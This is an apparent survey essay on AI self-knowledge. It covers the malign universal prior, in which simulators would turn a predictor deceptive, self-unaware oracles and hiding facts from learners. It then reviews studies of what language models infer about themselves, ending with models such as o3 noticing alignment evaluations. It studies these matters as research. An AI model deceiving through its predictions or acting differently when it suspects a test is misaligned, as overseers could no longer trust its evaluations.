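The simulators' program competes with an ordinary one that simulates our universe and then specifies the location of M's camera in it. Specifying one camera in a universe takes many bits. The simulators save some of these bits because they care only about important decisions that are made using a version of the universal prior in which their own universe has a short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. With the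 one-in-a-billion figure, concentrating on these cases gives the simulators an advantage of a factor of a trillion, or about 40 bits.

If the simulators' program saves those 40 bits but needs 30 extra bits for its own machinery, its prior probability is about 1,000 times that of the ordinary program. If it needs 60 extra bits, its prior probability is about a millionth of the ordinary program's. Nobody knows the true lengths, and no program can compute them in general, so estimates of them can make the argument plausible but cannot prove it.

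Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, connects the argument to an agent's ignorance of itself. Wyeth had thought that if a sound prior gives simulators substantial weight, then so should we, and nobody has attacked anything. He changed his mind because the universal prior omits something we know, namely that whatever makes predictions about our universe is part of it and has to run on something. Under that prior, data could equally come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Data from a sensor on a computer therefore looks like a coincidence, which simulators interested in decision-makers would explain. Wyeth compares this to someone who, amazed to be a mind and not a rock, concludes that a mind must have made the world.

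If this is right, leaving M out of its own prior would make M *more* inclined to believe in makers. They would be the wrong makers, because the hypothesis is about simulators in another universe and gives M no information about the woman who tossed the coin.

### Whether the simulators could succeed

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then starts to deceive must be longer than one that always predicts correctly. Xu answers that the deception adds no length, because it follows from the goals of beings who evolved inside the program and doesn't have to be written in. Another objection is that simulators with different goals would cancel one another out. Xu replies that a hundred equally influential groups could each act with 1 per cent probability, so that each gets a hundredth of the gains on average.

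Michael Cohen raises a harder problem in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). The simulators live in the program's working memory and can't observe what it prints. Even if they know their physics completely, the rules that send data to the output could be anything. Cohen considers a machine with 80 output instructions and three possibilities for each, which gives $3^{80}$ combinations. The simulators have no evidence about which combination is the real one, so their intelligence doesn't help them guess it.

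In the discussion that follows, Christiano accepts that the simulators can't know the output rule, but points out that the ordinary program needs one too, and that reading a particular camera is a very complicated rule. If our universe were a Game of Life, the rule would have to track the magnetisation of a moving hard drive across the grid. The simulators could build many conspicuous signals at once, each suited to a different simple rule. They would only have to match more of the probable rules than an ordinary camera does by accident. Cohen doubts that sensible beings would use resources on signals that might not match the rule. Christiano replies that if they attempted it with a probability of 1 per cent, the hypothesis would lose only about 7 bits.

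The writer nostalgebraist objects in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can simulate people who use a practical substitute, but it has to favour programs that finish quickly, which would rule out a program that simulates a whole universe before printing anything. So the simulators can't influence any prior that they can predict.

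One commenter replies that influence doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can learn which signals a government trusts without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist accepts that there may be such a gap between understanding a search and carrying it out, but thinks the argument depends on this gap and nobody has shown that it exists. This objection seems the most serious one for any machine that somebody could build, but it leaves open whether the ideal prior, which no machine can use, has the problem.

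Wyeth adds that the simulators' world must be simple, produce life early and have enormous computing power, and that its inhabitants must care about other universes. The simulator hypothesis also loses probability each time an important decision passes and nothing strange happens. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior. Suppose people ask an oracle, a machine that honestly predicts outcomes, whether their president will look back with approval on fighting a war with aliens or on giving in to the aliens' demands. By ordinary reckoning, the war would go well. But simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and that most simulators have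 values closer to the aliens' than to ours. Those simulators would show it a president who approves of giving in and disapproves of war, so it predicts that giving in will win approval.

The oracle reasons like a machine that counts deceived and undeceived centres alike. Matolcsi's answer concerns decisions more than beliefs. A choice in the real world affects far more than the same choice in a brief simulation, so people should ask the oracle about expected value rather than probability. Matolcsi bets as if he lives in the real world, even when he thinks this improbable.

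### Keeping a learner ignorant of one subject

A designer might try to keep M from learning about one subject, such as people, instead of seeking a prior that is ignorant of everything. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (Christiano, 2021) considers this for a system trained to answer questions. The trainers want honest answers, but the system might instead learn to predict what a person would say. If it knew little about people, honest answers might be easier to learn.

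Christiano identifies two ways for the system to learn to imitate people anyway. It might reuse a model of people that it already has. Hiding information about people would help prevent this, but objects that people made reveal how people think, so some information will probably leak. Developers who filter real models' training data have the same difficulty. The system might also work out how to translate its own picture of the world into ours. Hiding information doesn't prevent this, because the answers people give during training reveal how they picture the world.

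He also distrusts any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a learner that keeps improving, and compares such methods to security through obscurity. He prefers methods that would work even if the system understood both people and its own training. He ranks hiding information low for these reasons, but would reconsider it if the alternatives failed.

Testing for ignorance is difficult too. In a comment on the post, Christiano considers training an adversary to extract the hidden facts from the learner. The adversary must start without those facts, because otherwise its success wouldn't show that they came from the learner. If the hidden fact were a random secret, a designer could repeat the whole procedure with different secrets, but she can't repeat it in worlds where people are different.

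Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has tried to define the goal precisely. When the prior links a wanted subject to a forbidden one, M should learn the wanted subject while learning as little as possible about the forbidden one. In Kosoy's first version, an adversary studies M's finished predictor and uses it to learn the forbidden subject. The designer scores higher when M makes fewer errors and the adversary makes more.

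One of Kosoy's examples shows how a predictor can leak information about its designer. Suppose each switch in a laboratory works with probability 1/2, and the predictor M learns which ones work from those the designer pressed. An ordinary learner would answer 0 or 1 for the pressed switches and 1/2 for the rest, so anyone who saw its answers could tell which switches she uses. If M instead answers 0 or 1 at random for the unpressed switches, its answers no longer reveal her habits. Its expected squared error on these switches doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, but fewer switches remain unpressed as training continues.

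Kosoy came to think that this adversary was too powerful, and proposed "antitraining" instead. The learning algorithm receives examples of both the wanted subject and the forbidden one, with the forbidden examples showing what M should not learn. M must still become accurate on the wanted subject, to within a chosen margin. M's ignorance is the average error that a hypothetical outsider makes when predicting the forbidden subject. The outsider starts from the prior, inspects M's predictor, and knows that it is accurate to within that margin. The outsider then sees some examples of the forbidden subject and predicts further ones as well as possible.

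The outsider needs those examples because M might store its knowledge in a code of its own. Without them, the outsider couldn't read the code and would wrongly rate M as ignorant. The examples let the outsider match the code to the subject much faster than it could learn the subject from scratch.

If the designer laid the laboratory's wiring herself, any accurate account of the wiring may reveal how she thinks. If it does, no algorithm can make M both accurate about the wiring and ignorant of how she thinks. Antitraining also requires examples of the subject it is meant to exclude, so to keep M from learning who built it, the designer would have to supply the training process with facts about herself.

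## World-models without a self, and the limits of self-knowledge

The designer could let M read everything about her, the laboratory and the machine called M, rather than hide facts about herself. She would only make sure that nothing in M's world-model is marked as M itself. M would then resemble Alexei, the video-game player who considers every possible game without considering himself. But M is inside the laboratory it models, unlike Alexei, who is outside the game.

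### An oracle with no "me"

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, proposed such a system in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). An oracle is a machine that only answers questions. Byrnes's oracle would learn to predict hidden parts of a large body of data, such as everything on the internet, from the rest. Its world-model would cover people, cities and computers, but no entry would be specially flagged as the system, a part of it, or an effect of its outputs.

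Suppose the system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It could learn from the news that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but it would not conclude that the project is "me". Byrnes argues that one cannot derive a first-person perspective from any amount of third-person information, and he compares this with David Hume's claim that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is".

This seems right as a matter of logic. Lewis's two gods know every fact about their world, but neither can work out which god he is. Demski and Garrabrant describe one way to fill this gap. Their agent has self-knowledge from introspection, hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. Byrnes's oracle would have only the hypotheses about the universe.

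Its operators could not talk to it, because it has no concept of its own inputs and outputs. They would instead search its world-model for, say, the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. The search would write the scenario to a disk, and the operators would read the cure from the disk.

The oracle could help to improve itself, as long as people asked about it in the third person. Byrnes imagines holding up a giant mirror, telling the system "This is a Self-Unaware AI Oracle", and asking how scientists might make such a system better. They could also record it doing a calculation and add the video to its data. This could work for the same reason that Perry could have explained how to mend a torn sack of sugar before he realised that the sack was his.

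A second question is harder to ask safely. Once the newspapers have reported the cure, the world-model will include a famous oracle in Mexico. If the operators then ask about Alzheimer's disease, the most likely scenario may be that scientists in Mexico consult their oracle and learn a treatment. To fill in the treatment, the system has to predict what the oracle would answer, and its prediction may not match what the system actually does. Byrnes suggests asking only for scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

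### What a self-model is worth to a predictor

One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it. Byrnes had offered an algorithm modelled on the human neocortex as an example of a self-unaware system, and the commenter pointed out that humans are aware of themselves.

The lamp in M's room shows how much a self-model can be worth. Suppose that each hour M computes a bit, by a procedure so complicated that the bit looks random from outside, and prints it. The designer then sets the lamp to green for a 1 and red for a 0, but makes a mistake one time in ten. M has to predict the colour before it prints the bit. If its hypotheses cannot refer to the bit, M can do no better than give each colour a probability of 1/2. A hypothesis that links the lamp to the bit M has just computed is right with probability 0.9, so on average it gains

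$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits an hour}$$

Even if this hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to $2^{40}$, it typically reaches even odds after about 75 hours. So whenever M's outputs affect what M sees next, hypotheses that include a self-model predict better and gain probability, unless something excludes them.

To learn about its own effects, a system has to know both what it did, such as writing a 0 into a register, and what followed, such as the programmers reading the register and changing their behaviour. One commenter suggested removing everything the system had influenced from the data, but doubted that anyone could do it. The commenter had worked for an advertising company that stripped customers' details from its data to meet a European legal standard. The company later found that it could still narrow down any customer's identity to about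 three people.

Byrnes would keep the data unchanged and cut off the system's knowledge of what it did. Programmers would flag some variables as part of the world-model and others as self-knowledge, then verify that the program never mixes them. He admits that a flaw in the code could still leak information about the hardware into the world-model. Because of the separation, M in the lamp example would keep losing about half a bit an hour for as long as the designer copied its output. The loss would be close to zero for a system that learned only from an archive its outputs never entered.

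### The selector and what it selects

Byrnes originally gave Solomonoff induction, which is prediction with the universal prior, as a clear case of self-unawareness. He argued that a hypercomputer, meaning a computer with unlimited power, that used it to predict the internet would never arrive at the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff Induction". After the discussion, he added that the hypercomputer only chooses a predictive algorithm, and that it is "not so obvious" whether the chosen algorithm is self-unaware. He also withdrew a claim that any system which takes an input, runs a deterministic computation and gives an output must be self-unaware. A commenter had pointed out that a program that learns by acting and receiving rewards can be deterministic too.

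The correction matters beyond Solomonoff induction, because a simple selection procedure with no model of itself can select a program that has one. Byrnes replied by imagining a vast list of world-models, none of which flags anything as "me", and a simple controller that chooses among them by their predictions. That would work if somebody could write such a list, but the universal prior covers every program, including those that flag something as "me".

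Some of those flags would help with prediction. A program that predicts the input from M's camera by simulating the universe also has to specify where in that universe the camera is. This pointer singles out M's position, but it is not yet the thought "I am here", because it picks out a camera rather than a thinker. A program that predicts text from the internet needs a pointer to the text, which may have nothing to do with the machine making the predictions. So what the selected program represents about M depends partly on where M's data comes from.

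Another commenter thought that a system is an agent if its world-model lets it vary its own actions and it chooses among them by their predicted consequences, so the word "me" was the wrong thing to look for. An oracle would not become an agent in this sense by storing the sentence "I am running on this specific computer", while a system that chose its text by the predicted consequences would be one even without that sentence. This test seems more useful than looking for "me", because it concerns what the system does with the information.

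A system without a self-model can still behave in ways that keep it running. Bacteria evolve ways to survive without representing themselves. Similarly, if people happen to shut down some prediction projects and keep others, the remaining projects will tend to have whatever biases helped them survive. Byrnes's follow-up, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, calls the self-unaware oracle "a rather extreme example" of building little more than a world-model.

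### A program that contains its own description

Even if the designer lets M model itself, M cannot find out some things. Whether a learner with the universal prior can consider itself at all depends on which hypotheses the designer admits. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, so the learner cannot consider itself if the designer admits only hypotheses whose probabilities a program can compute exactly. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that the standard version also admits hypotheses that a program can approximate from below, by producing lower bounds that rise towards the right value. The universal prior can be approximated this way, so it is one of the learner's own hypotheses.

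AIXI, the agent that plans with the mixture, is not lower semicomputable. It must find the action with the highest value, but it has only lower bounds on the values. Because those bounds may still rise, it can never tell from them which of two values is larger. A world that contains AIXI is therefore missing from AIXI's hypotheses.

Even an ordinary program cannot predict itself by running a complete copy of itself. The copy would reach the same step and start another copy, and so on without end. M could only use a shortcut or an approximation.

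Yet M can have its complete source code. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own full description and compute with it. To avoid an infinite regress of descriptions within descriptions, the program can consist of some instructions and a stored copy of them as text. The instructions write out the text twice, once as instructions and once as stored text. This produces the whole program, which is only about twice as long as the instructions alone.

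M can have its own code and still not know everything the code will do. Suppose M contains a module that always answers, within a minute, whether M will press the left button or the right one. If M is built to consult the module and then press the other button, the module will be wrong whatever it answers. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping the final route of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to disprove it. Most machines are not built this way, and M could often predict itself well, as people do. But no module can reliably predict every machine that can consult it.

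Too much self-knowledge can also interfere with decision-making. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If it is certain that it will take the ten, it cannot calculate the expected payoff of taking the five, because conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing zero by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse problem for an agent that uses logical proofs to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent tries to prove what it would get from each bill, takes the five if it can prove that the five is better, and otherwise takes the ten. If it searches for long enough, it takes the five, because it finds a valid proof that taking the ten would yield nothing. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic a false condition implies anything. Löb's theorem,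 a result about statements that concern their own provability, guarantees that the agent can find this proof.

### Models from inside the world

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to model an agent that is part of its world. In the usual "dualistic" model, the agent stands outside its world, as Alexei does, and affects it only through its actions. This suits a program that plays chess. In the paper's "physicalistic" model, the environment contains the agent, and the environment's hidden state $s$ includes facts about the agent that the agent cannot access.

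The agent's model gives probabilities to the hidden state, to each percept $e_i$ (what the agent observes) and to each of its own actions $a_i$:

$$\mu(s, a_1e_1 \ldots a_ne_n) = \mu(s)\prod_{i=1}^{n} \mu(a_i \mid s, h_{i})\,\mu(e_i \mid s, h_{i}, a_i)$$

where $h_{i}$ is everything that happened before step $i$. The factors for the actions make up the agent's model of itself. Everitt and colleagues require them always to be above zero, because an agent that gave an action probability zero could not condition on it and so could not consider it. The agent must therefore stay unsure of what it will do, even if its program is deterministic and leaves only one possibility.

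In this model an action is also evidence about the agent. Suppose M's circuits have a hidden fault with probability 0.1. A faulty M presses the left button with probability 0.8, and a sound one with probability 0.2. If M learns only that it has pressed left, its probability for the fault should rise to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. An agent that was missing from its own world-model could not draw this conclusion. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent needs an accurate self-model if it has to check, repair and upgrade itself without help. Byrnes's oracle avoids that need by leaving the repairs to people.

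### When the prior has to explain the agent's actions

The simplest way to put AIXI inside its world is to let the universal prior predict AIXI's actions along with its observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the result joint AIXI and show how it can fail.

In their example, each observation repeats the last action, as if M pressed one of two buttons and a lamp showed which. A person would learn this quickly, but for some sequences of presses the universal mixture never becomes reliably confident that the lamp will match the button. Each hypothesis has to predict the presses as well as the lamp, so a hypothesis that is right about the lamp can lose weight by predicting the presses badly. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem because it takes its actions as given instead of predicting them.

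No program can generate the sequence of actions that causes the failure, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions, so their result is about the worst case. They also find that normalising the mixture removes the failure in any deterministic environment.

Some programs stop or run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalising scales them up so that they do add up to 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests reading the shortfall as the probability that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. On this reading, joint AIXI can learn how the lamp works once normalising rules out the possibility that there is no next moment.

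### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

The underlying difficulty is meeting the grain of truth condition, which requires the prior to give the true hypothesis nonzero probability, when that hypothesis has to include the learner. Adding one missing agent to the hypotheses does not solve this. If two agents model each other and one adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change, and the other agent's hypotheses may not include the new policy.

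Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this problem in 2015 with reflective oracles. In mathematics, an oracle is a device that a program can consult for answers that no program could compute. Ordinary oracles form a hierarchy, and each can answer questions about weaker machines but not about machines that use the oracle itself. A reflective oracle can answer questions about both. A program asks it whether a given machine, which may consult the same oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

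Letting the oracle answer randomly prevents a contradiction. For example, a machine could query the oracle on whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle tosses a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

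The designer can now let M's hypotheses be all the machines that use a given reflective oracle. An agent that plans over these hypotheses can itself run on a machine with that oracle, so its hypotheses include the worlds that contain it. Programs can approximate some reflective oracles, with answers that converge over time. Wyeth and Hutter consider this version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Its main limitation is that it assumes unlimited computing power, so they find it unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. Demski and Garrabrant add that such agents know every consequence of their beliefs, which no real machine does.

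### Learning which universe one lives in

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds a general theory of agents that belong to the worlds they model. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that assigns joint probabilities to the agent's actions and observations. The agent averages over universes to get a mixture, $\rho$. At each step it uses $\rho(a_t \mid h_t)$ to predict its own action and $\rho(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)$ to predict what it will observe after acting. It then updates on both the action and the observation. AIXI updates its hypotheses only on what it observes, so it doesn't treat its own choices as evidence about its world.

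The main convergence theorem adapts Blackwell and Dubins's result about merging opinions. The true universe, $\upsilon$, combines the true environment with the agent's actual policy. With probability 1 under $\upsilon$, the probabilities $\rho$ assigns to future events converge to those $\upsilon$ assigns, so the agent's predictions about itself and the rest of the world both become correct.

The theorem assumes a grain of truth, which here means that for some constant $c > 0$, $\rho$ assigns every finite history at least $c$ times the probability that $\upsilon$ assigns it. For agents that plan with $\rho$, it also assumes a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that $\rho$ assigns every history and every next action a probability above zero. Like Everitt and colleagues' requirement, this is needed because a planner must be able to consider actions that it will not take.

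The grain of truth is much harder to secure here than for a lamp or a coin. If the designer changes the weights in M's prior, M may act differently, which changes the true universe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to prove that suitable priors exist. It also offers an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a universal mixture over machines that can consult an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. This inductor stays closer to Solomonoff induction, but every agent that uses the oracle must have the same prior, and each agent can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

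Correct predictions do not guarantee good choices. The paper also proves that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to reach its best policy, even when its prior has a grain of truth. The proof builds on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, under which an agent never tries the actions that would correct its beliefs.

The theory also affects what M can infer about its makers. A prior that favours short programs gives extra weight to universes in which the agent and its surroundings share code. Suppose M's policy and the laboratory's control system each take 1,200 bits to describe, but both use the same 1,000-bit routine. Describing them together takes only about 1,400 bits, so the pair's prior weight is roughly $2^{1000}$ times what it would be if M treated the two as independent. M therefore learns something about the control system when it observes its own behaviour.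 *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that every universal prior of this type links agents to their environments to some extent. It also gives a shared origin as one reason why real agents resemble each other, so M might learn about its makers' other machines by observing itself.

### Existence takes less information than behaviour

Every universe in this framework has a place for the agent's actions, so a prior over such universes includes the agent, though it may leave the agent's actions very uncertain. The limits on self-prediction also concern what the agent will do, and they do not make it hard to learn that the agent exists. In the comments on his post, Byrnes grants that a system could believe that it is a predictive world-model, probably running on some physical hardware, without knowing what the hardware is. The system could hold this true belief without simulating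 itself.

M could then identify its hardware by matching records. Suppose M prints 40 random-looking bits and records that it printed them. It later reads in a newspaper that a machine in Mexico printed the same 40 bits that day. An unrelated machine would match by chance only about once in $2^{40}$ times, so M can be almost certain that it is the machine in Mexico. M reaches this conclusion by remembering one output as its own, without predicting any of its own behaviour.

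This is consistent with Byrnes's comparison with Hume, because "I printed these bits" is already a first-person record. One such record is enough to connect M to everything it has read about the machine. Without one, M could know that the machine in Mexico is running, what its source code is and who built it, and still have no belief about which machine M is. So incomputability and the regress of self-simulation prevent M only from knowing the details of its behaviour. To keep M from forming the first-person belief, the designer has to rely on the separation Byrnes proposes, which has to cover every trace of M's activity that could reach the world-model.

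## What language models infer about themselves and their training

Developers of chatbots do not attempt the separation that Byrnes proposed for his oracle. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In a chat, special markers also show which turns are the user's and which are the model's. The traces that would let M recognise itself are therefore part of a chatbot's ordinary input, and researchers can test what models infer from them.

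The comparison with M holds only in part, because a neural network doesn't store a set of fixed probabilities. Its weights, the numbers that determine its output, start out random and change during training. The inductive biases from its architecture and starting weights work somewhat like a prior, but nobody can read them as a list of hypotheses and their probabilities.

A trained network with frozen weights comes closer. It gives a probability to every possible text, and for a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$ these probabilities satisfy

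$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(xy)}{p(x)}$$

where $xy$ is the prompt followed by the continuation. This is the conditioning rule. But the network conditions on the text *beginning* with $x$, which is different from $x$ being true. A prompt that opens "I am a lighthouse keeper" makes more likely whatever lighthouse keepers, liars and novelists write next. The network's starting point is also far from ignorant, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of text, most of it by people. If it has any default expectation about who "I" is, it should expect a human being.

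### Models that developers tell what they are

A chatbot that answers "I am an AI" may have inferred this, but it usually had no need to. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced where models' statements about themselves come from, using two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers published their training text and many intermediate versions. Most training text is used in pretraining, the long first phase in which a network learns to predict ordinary writing. This produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller set of examples they have chosen, such as sample dialogues between a user and an assistant.

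Šekrst examined 66 versions of OLMo 2 from pretraining and three later stages, and compared about 90,000 continuations with the training text. Stock sentences in which a model denies being conscious were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the fine-tuning dialogues. Those dialogues make up only about one token in 6,700 (around 0.6 billion against 4 trillion), but they were enough to make the model speak in the first person as an AI by default.

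The default was fragile, however. When Šekrst asked the fine-tuned model to write its own diary, it described a typical human day. When asked for a fictional AI's diary, it wrote entries that read like an AI's in 12 of 25 cases. Leaving out the chat markers removed most of the trained self-description, a larger effect than any rewording of the question had.

Conditioning on a piece of formatting could change a model's answer to "What are you?" from "I was born in Ohio" to "I am a language model" without changing any weights. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model has learned that an AI answers this question in one of every 10,000 texts that contain it. Suppose also that the marker for an assistant's turn comes before the answer in half of the texts where an AI answers, and in one in a million of the others. Seeing the marker then multiplies the odds that an AI is answering by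 500,000, from 1 to 9,999 up to about 50 to 1.

Šekrst argues that a language model's statement about itself is evidence for what it reports only if it is about the machine producing it and the reported state helped to cause it. The models in the study failed one condition or the other. This undermines trained denials of consciousness as evidence just as much as trained claims to it. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger systems with more elaborate training may give steadier answers.

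A broader test of self-knowledge supports the same conclusion. Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024), in *Me, Myself, and AI*, introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested 16 models on it. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), the dataset's tasks include reporting facts about oneself, recognising one's own text, and identifying the setting in which one is running. Chat models did better on the dataset than the base models they came from but had no such advantage on tests of general knowledge, as one would expect if fine-tuning taught them facts about themselves.

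Even a well-informed model can mean several things by "I", such as its weights, the character it plays in chats, or the whole family of models it belongs to. *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs* describes the identities of current systems as incoherent and malleable. In its experiments, telling a system to adopt a different one of these identities could change its actions as much as giving it different goals. A chatbot's developers partly decide what kind of thing "I" refers to, whereas M's designer had to worry only about whether M would find out which machine it was.

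### Models that have never read about language models

To see what a model concludes about itself when nobody tells it what it is, researchers can train it on text from before such models existed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists another family, Ranke-4B, with cut-off years from 1913 to 1946.

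The cut-offs do produce ignorance of later events. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how surprising descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 were to their model, with lower-probability text counting as more surprising. Surprise rose for events after the cut-off, but stayed comparatively flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model of similar size. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a modern model to pretend it is in the past does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only through cause and effect.

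In *ArisC's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, ArisC reports that Talkie answers that it is a man and claims to remember its childhood. *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?* reproduces a fuller answer, in which Talkie describes itself as an unmarried writer, born in Virginia in 1856, who studied law but never practised. This evidence is thin, because neither post is a study and the question in the second practically asks for a description of a human being. Levine and colleagues report no tests of what Talkie takes itself to be.

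Still, the answers are what conditioning on the text of 1930 ought to give, because nearly everyone who wrote "I" in it was a person. The play that gave English the word "robot" reached New York in 1922, so a model with Talkie's training text could have assigned a low but nonzero probability to its answers coming from a machine. It would then need evidence to raise that probability. A person who has never read about chatbots might grow suspicious on noticing that strangers keep asking unrelated questions and that there is nothing to see or touch. Whether Talkie could infer from such evidence that it is a machine is worth testing, and its answers so far show no sign of this reasoning.

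Talkie may not have a false belief at all. Under Šekrst's first condition, "I was born in 1856" is a report about the machine only if "I" refers to the machine. The sentence may instead continue a story about a character, in which case Talkie has no first-person belief to correct.

### How a removed subject gets back in

Keeping text from after 1930 out of Talkie's training data proved difficult, because modern documents can carry the wrong date and old books can have new introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to find and remove documents with anachronisms. An earlier version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

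More modern influences reached Talkie after pretraining. Levine and colleagues at first avoided modern chat transcripts and taught Talkie to converse from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers. The average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but after this stage the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the list format common on the web. Talkie could pick up some of a modern chatbot's habits without any document describing one. M's designer would have the same problem if she removed her name from every file and then graded M's work herself.

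Filtering can work much better for a body of technical detail. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about biology relevant to weapons. The models lacked that knowledge but were not noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. When the researchers then fine-tuned them on text about the removed subject, the models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. This was far more than models that had learned the subject and then been trained to suppress it could withstand.

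The filtered models did not infer the missing knowledge, and further training restored it only slowly. But they could still use it when it appeared in the prompt. Talkie, which had read nothing about digital computers, also learned from its prompt on a small scale. After seeing a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, it wrote a correct function for decoding a cipher by changing one plus sign in the encoding function to a minus.

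These results are limited evidence about whether a filter can hide a model's own nature from it. A laboratory procedure consists of many separate details, few of which can be inferred from the rest of biology. That a machine is producing the text is a single fact, and much of a model's input is evidence about it. A filter that hides laboratory procedures well could therefore easily fail to hide this fact. Similarly, M could learn that it was running long before it could predict its own behaviour.

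A filter can also be useful without keeping a model ignorant. Suppose a developer removes stories about deceitful machines because she fears they teach a model to expect deceit of itself. The model may still work out later that machines can deceive. The developer has lowered the prior odds of a hypothesis without ruling it out, and a model that understands the hypothesis need not act on it.

### Facts that no training document states

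Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models infer facts that their training data never state. They fine-tuned models on documents that gave only the distances between a code-named city and known cities. Three such distances are usually enough to locate a city. After training, the models could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, with none of the documents in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. They had learned about Paris and the locations of other cities in pretraining, but had to infer that the code name referred to Paris. This kind of inference was unreliable for smaller models and for more complicated hidden facts.

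In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the models themselves. They fine-tuned one model to choose the riskier option in economic decisions and another to write computer code with security flaws. When asked, the first model described itself as inclined to take risks, and the second described its code as insecure. The fine-tuning examples showed these behaviours but never described them, so the models' answers are a clearer case of self-knowledge than a chatbot's statement that it is an AI.

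An outsider who read the same examples might reach the same description, so the model may have learned about itself only as M's neighbour might learn about M. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. The researchers trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether it would favour a short-term option over a long-term one, and trained other models to predict that model's answers from the same data. The model predicted itself better than the others did. When the researchers changed its behaviour by further training, its predictions changed to match.

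Binder and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to information about themselves. The effect appeared on simple tasks but not on harder ones, so it is a modest form of self-prediction, which is impossible in full. It also concerns what a model tends to do, so a model could predict its own answers well and still infer that it is a human.

### Recognising a test

Researchers can check a model's inferences about its surroundings more easily, because they know the right answers. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test of an AI system or from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5. Gemini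 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. The researchers raised the possibility of a test in their question, so the models had to infer only which cases were tests.

Language models sometimes raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied the company's model o3 over a period of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. At several points in that period, they gave o3 alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model wrote in its reasoning that it might be facing such an evaluation in 2 per cent of them at first, rising to 20.6 per cent.

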